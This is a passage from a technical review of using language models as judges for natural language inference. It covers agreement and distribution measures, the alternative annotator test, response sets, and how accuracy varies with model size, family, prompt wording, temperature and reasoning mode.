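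Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In a small check by Chan and colleagues, two people judged whether explanations succeeded. Gemma agreed with one of them on 76.9% of the explanations, slightly more often than the two people agreed with each other (76.0%). But its kappa with that person was lower, at 0.392, than the kappa between the two people, 0.427. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 62% between Gemma and that person and 58% between the two people.

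A judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between human annotators on the same items. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.801 between expert annotators, but their experts were checking answers against a reference answer, which leaves less room for interpretation than NLI does. They called a judge "super-consistent" if its kappa was more than one standard deviation above the human average. Four of their 54 models met this threshold, which the researchers say could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments.

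When a judge agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other, the likely reason is that it predicts the majority label well. On an item with label shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a judge that always gives the majority label agrees with a random annotator 60% of the time, while two random annotators agree 46% of the time. Any judge that reliably predicts the majority will have this advantage, even if it does not model why some annotators disagree.

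Kappa computed against the majority label still treats all mismatches on an item alike, whether or not any annotator chose the judge's label. Comparing the judge with each annotator separately, as Han and colleagues did, takes the minority votes into account.

### Distance between label distributions

Instead of reducing the votes to one label, a researcher can compare the whole distribution of human labels with the judge's. Let *p* be the human shares and *q* the judge's probabilities for the three labels. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

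TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ × Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues used, compares each distribution with their average, *m* = ½(*p* + *q*):

JS(*p*, *q*) = √(½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*)), where KL(*p*, *m*) = Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

This also runs from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues use a third measure, the sum of the squared differences. A judge that gives only one label assigns a probability of 1 to that label and 0 to the others. Its possible answers on the item with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score as follows.

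| Share who chose the judge's label | Accuracy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.26 |

All three distances differ between the two wrong answers. For a judge that gives one label, total variation is 1 minus the share of annotators who chose that label. Its average over a test is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the judge.

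The majority label also has the smallest distance on every measure for every item, so a judge limited to one label cannot improve its score by imitating the minority. Recognising disagreement improves a judge's score on these measures only if the judge can express that disagreement, for example by giving a probability for each label. A panel can express it through its vote shares, though panels of similar models do this less well than their size suggests.

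Models in 2020 were poor at matching the distribution of human labels. On the MNLI items, Nie and colleagues found that their nine models had average Jensen–Shannon distances from the human distribution of between 0.306 and 0.317, where lower is closer. A uniform guess, which gives each label a probability of one third, scored 0.302, better than all nine models. The distance between two groups of 100 people was only 0.070. The models did beat the uniform guess on the SNLI items.

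Another weakness of the measure is that the uniform guess scores well when people are divided, even though it is useless as a judge because it gives the same answer to every pair. A low distance is therefore impressive only if it is well below the uniform guess's distance. Researchers also need many labels per item, since a distribution estimated from five votes can be far from that of a larger crowd.

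### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address a more practical decision, whether a researcher can use a model in place of human annotators. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. It compares the model with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the standard:

1. Leave out annotator *j*. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with *j*.
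2. Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as *j*, and ρ(*j*) the share on which *j* does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(*j*) − ε. The allowance ε lets the model do slightly worse, because it is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

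If ρ(model) is 0.80 and ρ(*j*) is 0.85, the model can win with an allowance of ε = 0.1, provided there are enough items to make the result significant, but not with ε = 0. To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues recommend averaging ρ(model) over the annotators, since the number of wins does not show how large the wins were.

The test penalises minority answers less than accuracy does. If three people label an item entailment and two label it neutral, accuracy against the majority label treats neutral and contradiction as equally wrong. In the test, a model that answers entailment ties with the three and beats the two, while a model that answers neutral ties with all five. When one of the three is left out, for instance, the other four are evenly split, so entailment and neutral each agree with half of them. A model that answers contradiction loses to all five.

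Passing the test shows that the model is an acceptable substitute for these annotators, which is a low standard if they were careless. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. In ChaosNLI, which was built for a different purpose, well over a thousand people each labelled some of the items, so a researcher who wanted to run the test on NLI would probably do better to recruit a few people to label the same pairs. Chan and colleagues' check of 104 explanations had enough items for the test but one annotator too few.

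### Allowing several acceptable labels

All the measures so far use one label from each annotator. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this loses information, since an annotator may find two labels reasonable but pick one because the instructions require it. They call finding more than one label reasonable "rating indeterminacy", and propose asking annotators for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable.

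When annotators can choose only one label, their votes don't show how many of them would also accept another. Imagine two groups of 100 annotators. In the first, 60 people accept only entailment and 40 accept only neutral. In the second, 30 accept only entailment, 10 accept only neutral, and 60 accept both and toss a coin. On average, both groups produce 60 votes for entailment and 40 for neutral. But neutral is acceptable to 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second, so a judge's answer of neutral is much more defensible in the second.

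No analysis of the votes can distinguish these groups. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from single choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right. NLI's neutral label means that the hypothesis is neither supported nor ruled out, so annotators torn between two labels cannot use it to record that. Covering every combination of the three labels would require seven options.

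Response sets can be scored in two ways. For each label *k*, let *a*ₖ be the share of people who include it in their set. These shares can add up to more than 1, and in the second group they are 0.9 for entailment and 0.7 for neutral. A researcher can count every label with *a*ₖ above a chosen cutoff as correct, which rewards a judge for giving any acceptable answer. Alternatively, the judge can give response sets too, and the researcher can calculate the mean squared error between its shares *b*ₖ and the human ones:

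MSE = (1 / *K*) × Σ (*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

Here *K* is the number of labels. This rewards a judge for accepting the same range of answers as people do.

The choice of method can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on deciding whether online comments are toxic. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets, but the standard method, with one label per rater, ranked it seventh. The standard method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first, although it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The rankings differed because people and models resolved their uncertainty differently when they had to choose one answer.

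This is a toxicity task, and the study's eleven tasks cover properties such as relevance and factuality as well as NLI. The effect may be smaller for NLI, since only 17% of the responses that Jiang and colleagues collected contained more than one label, even though people were known to disagree on most of the items. But where the leading judges are only a few items apart, even a small effect could change which one ranks first.

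Some evidence suggests that an extra label helps annotators agree. Chen and colleagues added an "ambiguous" label for pairs in which it was unclear whether both texts referred to the same thing. Three of the researchers labelled 102 pairs separately and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, well above what the SNLI annotators achieved with three labels. The comparison is loose, since the researchers were experts applying their own guidelines to different texts.

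### The case for keeping the majority label

There are good reasons to use the majority label. It simplifies annotation and makes models easier to evaluate, as Madaan and colleagues note. A judge that must return one verdict also needs one target, and the distances above confirm that the majority label is the best single answer. Researchers concerned that some majorities are too narrow can set an agreement threshold and drop the items that fall below it.

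Filtering solves part of the problem. At *t* = 0.8, no other label can have more than 20% of the votes, so every wrong answer is unpopular and treating them all alike does little harm. In Chan and colleagues' study, Gemma ranked first with and without the threshold, so the threshold did not affect the choice of judge.

An item can have more than one reasonable answer even when agreement is high. In one MNLI item, a speaker says that a man donates a lot of the material but not everything, and that "we" buy the rest. The hypothesis is that he donates all of the material. Of 100 annotators, 89 called this a contradiction, so the item passes the filter. But Chan and colleagues point out that both statements could be true if "all" means everything the man has, rather than everything the speaker needs.

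Asking each annotator for a single label can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators accept only entailment, while the other 40 accept both entailment and neutral and toss a coin to choose between them. The expected vote is 80 to 20 for entailment, which just meets the threshold, although 40 annotators would have accepted neutral.

People may also agree only because they share an assumption. In an SNLI item from Chen and colleagues, the premise is that a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators said contradiction, which is right only if both sentences describe the same scene. That assumption is reasonable when an explanation was written for a particular premise, but not when a fact-checker compares a claim with whatever a search turns up. When Chen and colleagues gave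 Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 1,143 pairs of the second kind, only 37% of its contradiction labels were correct. The researchers had picked pairs that had already misled another model, and Gemini 1.0 is now old, but filtering items by annotator agreement would not have revealed the weakness.

The most serious objection to filtering is that it removes the kind of item the judge may later have to label. Chan and colleagues wanted statements whose conflict was debatable, but they chose their judge on items with at least 80% agreement. A high score on those items shows that the judge gets clear cases right, which is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how the judge handles contested ones.

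A researcher can keep the contested items and still use a single verdict by giving the judge credit equal to the share of annotators who chose its label. This credit is 1 minus the total variation distance between the verdict and the annotators' label distribution. The highest possible average score is the average majority share, roughly 62% on the full MNLI set. On the item about boats and their pilots, where contradiction got 48 votes, neutral 45 and entailment 7, a judge would score 3 points less for answering neutral than for answering contradiction, and 41 points less for answering entailment. The calculation uses the existing human labels and the judge's answer to each item. Li and colleagues have published those answers for 32 models.

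## How accuracy varies with model family and size

Within a model family, larger models are usually more accurate NLI judges. Size is normally measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and is given in billions (B). Size is a poor guide to accuracy across families. Two 70B models can differ by nearly nine percentage points in accuracy, and some large models score below much smaller ones.

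### Accuracy and size within a family

In the March version of their study, Chan and colleagues tested eleven models in non-thinking mode on all 1,599 MNLI items in ChaosNLI. The models included Qwen3 from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, and Tulu and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, all items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 52.47% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 51.34% |
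| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 62.60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 60.41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 68.36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33B | 71.36% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7B | 57.72% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 32B | 64.79% |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | 8B | 65.60% |
| Tulu-3-70B | 70B | 61.41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 70.29% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A gap between two models must be about 3.3 points to be statistically significant if their errors are unrelated, but a smaller gap is enough if they tend to make the same errors. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on MNLI, and at that correlation a gap of about 2.6 points is significant.

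By this standard, most of Qwen3's improvement with size is real. Accuracy rises by 11.3 points from 1.7B to 4B and by 8.0 points from 8B to 14B. The 3.0-point gain from 14B to 32B is significant only if the two models share many of their mistakes, as models from one family probably do. The two smallest models differ by only 18 items, too few to rank one above the other. Both score just five or six points above the 46.34% accuracy of always answering "entailment".

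The later version tested newer models and reported its main scores at *t* = 0.8. The table shows three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the winning judge, Gemma-4-31B-it. The error counts are calculated from the 289 items at that threshold. The last column shows how often each model's own explanations succeeded, as judged by Gemma.

| Model, non-thinking mode | Judge accuracy, *t* = 0.8 | Errors on 289 items | Success at writing explanations |
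|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 59.17% | 118 | 11.28% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.58% | 33 | 13.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.08% | 20 | 44.10% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 94.46% | 16 | 45.64% |

Qwen3.5's accuracy rises by 29.4 points from 0.8B to 4B and by only 4.5 points from 4B to 27B, even though the second increase in size is larger. The 27B model still makes 39% fewer errors than the 4B model, but with so few items this gain is less certain than the first. It is statistically significant if the 4B model also makes at least eight of the 27B model's 20 errors, which is likely for two models from the same family.

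The 4B model is far weaker at writing explanations than at judging clear NLI items. It wrote successful explanations for 13.33% of the pairs, hardly more than the 0.8B model, while the 27B model succeeded more than three times as often. Recognising that one sentence follows from another is apparently much easier than writing a sentence that makes it follow. A small model may therefore be an adequate judge of clear cases even if it is poor at the task it is judging. This does not extend to contested cases, which *t* = 0.8 excludes. In the March scores, which include contested cases, Qwen3 kept improving well beyond 4B.

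A model size that is adequate for NLI may not be adequate for other kinds of judging, such as choosing the better of two chatbot responses. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3.5 models on such choices and measured their agreement with reference labels. The 4B model agreed on 63.79% of the pairs, the 9B model on 66.74% and the 27B model on 70.79%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 4B model was much closer to guessing on this task than on clear NLI items.

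Madaan and colleagues compared six models of different sizes on five NLI datasets. The scores separated stronger models from weaker ones, and later stages of training from earlier ones. Larger models also came closer to the human label distribution, though not as close as two groups of people are to each other. A larger judge may therefore be worth its cost to a researcher who wants probabilities for the three labels, even where it adds little accuracy on clear items.

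### Why the two sets of scores cannot be merged

Combining the two tables would make the newer models look far better than they are, because only the first table includes contested items. Chan and colleagues also changed the decoding settings and the prompt. The earlier prompt, used in March, asked whether the hypothesis was "a valid inference from the premise."

The closest comparison uses the later version's scores on all 1,599 items, which removes the difference in items but not the other two differences. The best score rose by 3.7 points between the versions, but the smallest models did worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 43.03%, compared with 52.47% for the slightly smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3.5-2B scored 48.03%, compared with 51.34% for Qwen3-1.7B. Alibaba's newer small models are unlikely to be worse than its older ones in general. The new prompt may have suited them less well, or they may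 have followed the instructions less reliably.

### Larger models that score lower

Tulu-3-70B got 67 fewer items right than Tulu-3.1-8B, a gap of 4.2 points, although it is almost nine times as large. Even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, chance in the choice of items would produce a gap this large only about 1.4% of the time. But the models also differ in training, because the 8B model is Tulu 3.1, a more recently trained update of Tulu 3.

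Qwen3-8B also scored below a smaller, newer model, Qwen3-4B, by 35 items, or 2.2 points. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 4B model came from a July 2025 update in which Alibaba released separate models for thinking and non-thinking modes, while the 8B model was the original release, which supports both.

Neither case shows that extra parameters make a judge worse. Olmo-3.1-32B beat the smaller Olmo-3-7B by 7.1 points, but it was also an updated version, so some of its lead may come from better training rather than size.

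The later version has two more reversals, both among recent models. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored below Gemma-4-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Terra. Any ranking of strong candidates at *t* = 0.8 calls for some caution, because a lead on 289 items must be at least six items, or 2.1 points, to be statistically significant, and larger if each model is right on some items that the other gets wrong.

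The Gemma comparison also depends on how size is measured. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has more parameters in total than Gemma-4-12B but uses fewer for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time, so only about 4B of its 26B parameters (the "A4B" in its name) are active for any token. Gemma-4-12B uses all 12B for every token. The total largely determines how much memory a model needs and how much knowledge it can store, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes.

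OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so it is unclear whether Sol is larger than Terra. Sol was better at writing explanations, succeeding on 62.05% of pairs in non-thinking mode against Terra's 44.10%, but Terra matched the majority label more often. Evidently, doing better at a harder task such as writing explanations does not reliably make a model a better judge.

### Families compared at similar size

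Accuracy differs between same-size models from different families by about as much as it rises when a model is made several times larger. Among the March models with 7B or 8B parameters, Tulu scored 65.60%, Qwen3 60.41% and Olmo 57.72%. Qwen3 led Olmo by 6.6 points at about 32B, and Llama-3.3 led Tulu by 8.9 points at 70B.

The last comparison is especially informative because the two models share an origin. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu-3-70B by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama-3.3-70B is Meta's own later model with the same size and design. The difference in accuracy therefore probably comes from how each developer trained its model to follow instructions.

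Training matters even more at the extremes. Madaan and colleagues' 8B base model never rose above chance on MNLI, whereas Tulu-3.1-8B scored 65.60% on MNLI's contested items. RoBERTa-large has only about 0.36B parameters, but with training on labelled NLI pairs it scored 63.54%, higher than Tulu-3-70B, which is nearly 200 times as large. The test partly measures knowledge of how annotators use the three labels, such as how likely something has to be before they call it entailment. A large model may lack this knowledge, which a small one can learn from examples.

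Kohli's nine judges extend the comparison to proprietary models. The accuracies below are 100% minus Kohli's reported error rates, and the parameter counts are the developers' published figures.

| Judge | Developer | Total / active parameters | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 33B / 33B | 71.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400B / 17B | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | not published | 68.3% |
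| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B / 37B | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | not published | 67.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 109B / 17B | 66.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 675B / 41B | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | not published | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | not published | 64.4% |

Qwen3-32B came first although it has by far the fewest parameters of the five models with published sizes. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 have about 20 times as many parameters in total, and also more active parameters. With 1,000 items, a gap has to be about 3.2 points to be statistically significant if the judges' errors overlap to the average degree, or 4.1 if they are unrelated. Qwen3-32B's lead over Mistral Large 3 exceeds both thresholds, its lead over DeepSeek-V3 exceeds only the first, and its lead over Llama 4 Maverick exceeds neither. Its score is close to the 71.36% that Chan and colleagues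 measured on the full set with a different prompt, so its result does not seem to depend on one sample or one wording.

The two Llama 4 models allow a cleaner test of total size, because they come from the same developer and release and have the same number of active parameters. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters and got 33 more items right. Kohli reports an error correlation of 0.435 between the two models, which implies that exactly one was right on about 245 items. McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.04 for a lead this large if the models were equally good. This is modest evidence that more total parameters help even when the active count stays the same. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differ by only two items, although OpenAI sells GPT-4o-mini as a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o.

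Proprietary models were not clearly more accurate than open-weight ones on MNLI. The five open-weight models averaged 68.6%, and the four proprietary ones averaged 66.2%. The two GPT-4o models, the oldest of the four, lowered the proprietary average, since Claude and Gemini together averaged 68.0%. In the later version of Chan and colleagues' study, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B-it also outperformed all three GPT-5.6 models. Open-weight judges are also useful for research because anyone can download a copy, keep it, and rerun the same model years later.

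### How the ranking changes with the dataset

The best judge on MNLI is often not the best on other datasets. In Kohli's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI, with a score of 84.2%, but third on MNLI, 3.5 points behind Qwen3-32B. A researcher would have chosen a different judge depending on which of the two datasets they used, although both have the same task and the same three labels.

Li and colleagues found much larger shifts among 32 mostly newer models. They used the same prompt as Kohli for MNLI and SNLI and drew 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI in nearly the same way.

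| Dataset | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 59.7% (Grok 4.6) | 66.0% | 72.0% (Kimi K3) |
| SNLI | 71.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 81.2% | 85.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Abductive | 84.4% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 90.6% | 93.5% (Grok 4.6) |

xAI's Grok 4.6 was the worst of the 32 judges on MNLI and the best on abductive inference. The difference may come from how Grok applies the MNLI labels, since a lack of ability would not easily explain it. Abductive inference only requires a judge to say which of two events is more likely, while MNLI also requires it to decide how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailment and how unlikely to count as contradiction. A judge that sets these thresholds more strictly or loosely than the annotators will lose many points on MNLI even if it understands every sentence. A researcher could test this explanation by checking whether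 Grok overuses one of the labels in the votes that Li and colleagues published.

Other models' ranks also varied widely between datasets. Claude Opus 5 ranked 13th on MNLI, second on SNLI and fourth on abductive inference. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on MNLI but 23rd on SNLI, and OpenAI's o4-mini ranked third on MNLI but 25th on abductive inference. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because MNLI scores span only 12.3 points and a few correct answers can move a model several places. But chance cannot explain the largest differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 was in the middle on MNLI, at 15th, but scored ten points below the average on SNLI.

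Models from the same developer often ranked close together on a dataset. Moonshot AI's models took first, second and fourth place on MNLI. On abductive inference, xAI's two models took the top two places and three of Google's four took fifth to seventh. This is consistent with a developer's training methods leading its models to apply the labels in similar ways. But those ways of applying the labels do not work equally well on every dataset, as Kimi K2.6's fall on SNLI shows, so a family's good results on one dataset are weak evidence that it will do well on another.

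The results also suggest that general progress in AI has done little for accuracy on contested MNLI items. The best of the 32 models scored 72.0%, only 0.2 points more than Qwen3-32B had in Kohli's test. The 32 models averaged 66.0%, slightly below the 67.5% average of the nine older models Kohli tested. The highest score rose a little more on SNLI, from 84.2% to 85.3%, and on abductive inference, from 91.2% to 93.5%. The MNLI labels leave room for higher accuracy, since the majority labels of Nie and colleagues' two groups of annotators matched on 86% of a sample, and Gemma scored 75.05% with a prompt that explains the labels.

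All of these scores are for English. Chan and colleagues say a shortage of good NLI datasets in other languages makes their work hard to extend. Rankings already change between two collections of English sentences, so a researcher who needs a judge for Swahili or Thai cannot rely on the English ranking and would need speakers of the language to label a set of test items.

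## How the prompt and thinking mode change the verdict

A model's verdicts also depend on how a researcher runs it. In the March version of their study, Chan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave the majority label on 71.36% of the MNLI items when it answered immediately, but on only 55.47% when it reasoned first. That 15.9-point gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 32 models Li and colleagues compared on MNLI. Rewording the prompt has had much smaller effects so far, although wording may matter more when a model reasons about it.

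### Where the prompt draws the line

Chan and colleagues defined the labels for their judges in both versions, but changed the definition of entailment. In March, the hypothesis had to be a "valid inference" from the premise, which encourages a strict reading of entailment. In October, it had to be "most likely true given the premise," which is the common-sense reading.

The two definitions can produce different labels for the same pair. In one MNLI item, a man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. Of 100 annotators, 94 chose entailment, and a judge using the October definition should agree. But Adrin might only be testing the pistols or making a threat, so a judge using the March definition could reasonably answer neutral, which the test would count as wrong.

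Two cutoffs, *a* and *b*, can express the difference. Let *q* be the judge's estimate of the hypothesis's probability given the premise. The judge answers entailment if *q* ≥ *a*, contradiction if *q* ≤ *b*, and neutral otherwise. If *q* is 0.95 for Adrin, the answer is entailment when *a* = 0.8 and neutral when *a* = 0.99.

"Most likely true" is looser than "valid inference", but it does not set the cutoffs between labels either. If any probability above one half counted as most likely true, and any below it as most likely false, almost nothing would be neutral. The October prompt describes neutral only as neither of the other two labels, so the model has to decide which probabilities count as neutral.

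A strict reading can also turn contradictions into neutrals. In one MNLI item, the premise is that the DSM, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, is "of course" informed by social values, and the hypothesis is that it is mostly concerned with medical inputs rather than social values. Of 100 annotators, 61 called this a contradiction. But both sentences could be true if social values have some influence on the handbook and medical inputs have much more, so a judge that reserves contradiction for statements that cannot both be true would answer neutral. Because 1,016 of the 1,599 MNLI items have a majority label other than neutral, a judge that becomes stricter than the annotators stands to lose more agreement with them than it gains.

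Researchers have mostly tried to avoid this problem by using familiar wording. Chan and colleagues used instructions typical of NLI research because earlier work had found judges highly sensitive to complex or novel ones. Kohli used the standard label names without defining them, reasoning that most NLI data in models' training uses those names. But NLI researchers have used both strict and loose definitions, so the names don't specify which one the annotators followed.

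### Rewording, reordering and asking for reasoning

Kohli reran all nine judges on the same 1,000 MNLI items, changing one thing each time. The scores below are for the panel, whose answer is the label most of its judges chose.

| Condition | Panel accuracy | Change in correct items |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 0 | 72.0% | |
| Reworded prompt | 72.5% | +5 |
| Labels listed in reverse order | 72.9% | +9 |
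| Temperature 0.5 | 71.8% | −2 |
| Chain of thought | 69.2% | −28 |

Chance could easily account for every difference except the one in the last row. A gain of nine items would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 21 items that one run got right and the other got wrong, which would be remarkably few. For a loss of 28 items the limit is about 200, and two runs of the same nine judges probably differ on fewer than that. So asking the judges to reason before answering (chain of thought) probably lowered the panel's accuracy. It also made the judges' errors more alike.

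These results are weaker evidence about a single judge. If a new wording makes one judge get ten more items wrong and another get ten more right, the panel's score may not change. The rewording may also have left the meaning of the labels unchanged, and so tested sensitivity to phrasing, not to the definition of entailment. A direct test would run one judge with each of Chan and colleagues' two definitions and change nothing else.

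The order of the options seems to matter less in NLI than in tasks where a judge chooses the better of two responses. In one such task, Kohli found that all nine judges favoured the response labelled A, even though the prompt included a warning against this bias. In NLI the options are the same three words every time, and reversing their order barely changed the panel's accuracy.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

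For the October version, Chan and colleagues ran every model with the settings Alibaba recommends for Qwen3.5 instead of at temperature 0. In non-thinking mode, these include a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which excludes the least likely words from sampling. The verdicts of the chosen judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, therefore involved some randomness.

A temperature *T* raises the probability of each possible answer to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

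*p*ₖ(*T*) = *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose a judge gives the three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At *T* = 0.7 these become 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. Top-p then keeps the smallest set of most likely labels whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8, which here is the first two. The judge therefore returns its first choice 73% of the time and its second 27%. If its first choice had started at 0.8, the judge would have returned that label every time under the same settings.

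Randomness therefore mainly affects the verdicts the judge is unsure of, many of which are on items that also divide people. A researcher who reruns the October judge should expect most labels to stay the same and some close ones to change. Setting the temperature to 0 avoids this. Another option is to run the judge several times and take its most common answer, but the benefit varies between models. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested repeated runs on judges that compare two answers to a question about an image, one criterion at a time. They counted a judge as right on a question only if it was right on every criterion. On open-ended questions, repetition raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 32.78% to 37.12%, and GPT-4o gained a similar amount, but the other models did not improve consistently.

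### Thinking mode in the March version

In March, thinking made small models more accurate and large models less accurate. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B gained about 5 points each, while the other four Qwen3 models and both Olmo models lost 11 to 16 points. Size had a clear effect in non-thinking mode but not with thinking, where the 0.6B model scored about 57%, slightly higher than the 32B model. Olmo-3-7B fell to roughly the score of a program that always answers entailment, or below it.

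Chance cannot explain the large losses. Qwen3-32B got 1,141 items right without reasoning and 887 with it, a difference that would be statistically significant however the two sets of errors overlapped. The gains of the two smallest models are also probably real, since they exceed the 3.3 points needed for significance when two judges' errors are unrelated.

Other reasoning models scored poorly too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.3-70B to reason, scored 51.7%, compared with 70.29% for Llama-3.3-70B itself. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was an exception, scoring 66.29% in thinking mode, but Chan and colleagues had no non-thinking score to compare it with.

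The comparison has three weaknesses. The thinking runs used a temperature of 0.6 and the non-thinking runs used 0, so two settings changed at once. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and both sizes of Olmo are also separately trained models. Separate training cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell for Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B, which use the same weights in both modes. Finally, every thinking run used the "valid inference" prompt, and a model that reasons at length about whether an inference is valid has many chances to find an exception.

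The October version did not repeat the comparison. All 13 of its models can reason before answering, but Chan and colleagues tested them as judges only in non-thinking mode. The results therefore don't show whether Gemma would have scored higher or lower than 75.05% with reasoning, or whether the phrase "most likely true" would have prevented the losses seen in March.

### The same models before and after reasoning

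Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They recorded the answers of seven models trained to reason, both before each model had written any reasoning and after it had finished. The weights and the question were the same both times. They took the highest-scoring of the three lettered options as the answer instead of drawing one at random, so temperature could affect the reasoning but not the final choice. They used every item in ChaosNLI, including the 1,599 from MNLI.

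| Model | MNLI before → after | SNLI before → after | Abductive before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 68.8% → 64.4% | 66.8% → 77.8% | 74.9% → 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66.6% → 68.9% | 61.5% → 75.0% | 83.9% → 87.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% → 67.2% | 68.9% → 76.4% | 83.2% → 86.0% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 61.4% → 60.9% | 73.8% → 77.5% | 81.9% → 86.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 67.0% → 64.0% | 54.5% → 75.6% | 83.4% → 88.8% |
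| Seed-OSS-36B | 70.5% → 61.4% | 76.6% → 77.7% | 86.8% → 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.7% → 67.2% | 59.6% → 77.2% | 79.3% → 87.2% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for all seven models on SNLI and on abductive inference, but it lowered accuracy for five of them on MNLI, by 0.5 to 9.1 points. Losses like the one in March therefore occur with more than one prompt and in more than one laboratory, although that one was unusually large. Such losses may be specific to the kind of item in MNLI.

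The "before" scores probably understate how well these models could do without reasoning, because their developers trained them to reason first. The clearest case is gpt-oss-20b, which scored 43.7% on MNLI before reasoning, less than it would have scored by always answering "entailment". Its 23.5-point gain reflects that unnatural condition more than the value of reasoning. The same problem would make the gains on SNLI look too large and the losses on MNLI look too small.

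Two of these models also appear in the March results for the same 1,599 items. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 68.9% after reasoning here and 51.7% in March, and Olmo-3-32B-Think scored 60.9% here and 50.6% in March. Something other than reasoning itself must explain these gaps of 17 and 10 points. Chen, Hull and colleagues used a different prompt, which asked whether the statement was true, undetermined or false given the context. They also obtained the answer differently, by ending the reasoning and reading off the scores for the options. Either difference could explain the gaps.

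### Tasks on which thinking helps

Reasoning helps judges considerably on some other tasks. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested the three smallest Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of chatbot responses in which one is known to be better. They used the same prompt with and without thinking, and similar temperatures (0.6 with thinking, 0.7 without). They showed every pair in both orders so that a judge could not gain from favouring one position.

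| Type of pair | 0.6B without → with | 1.7B without → with | 4B without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

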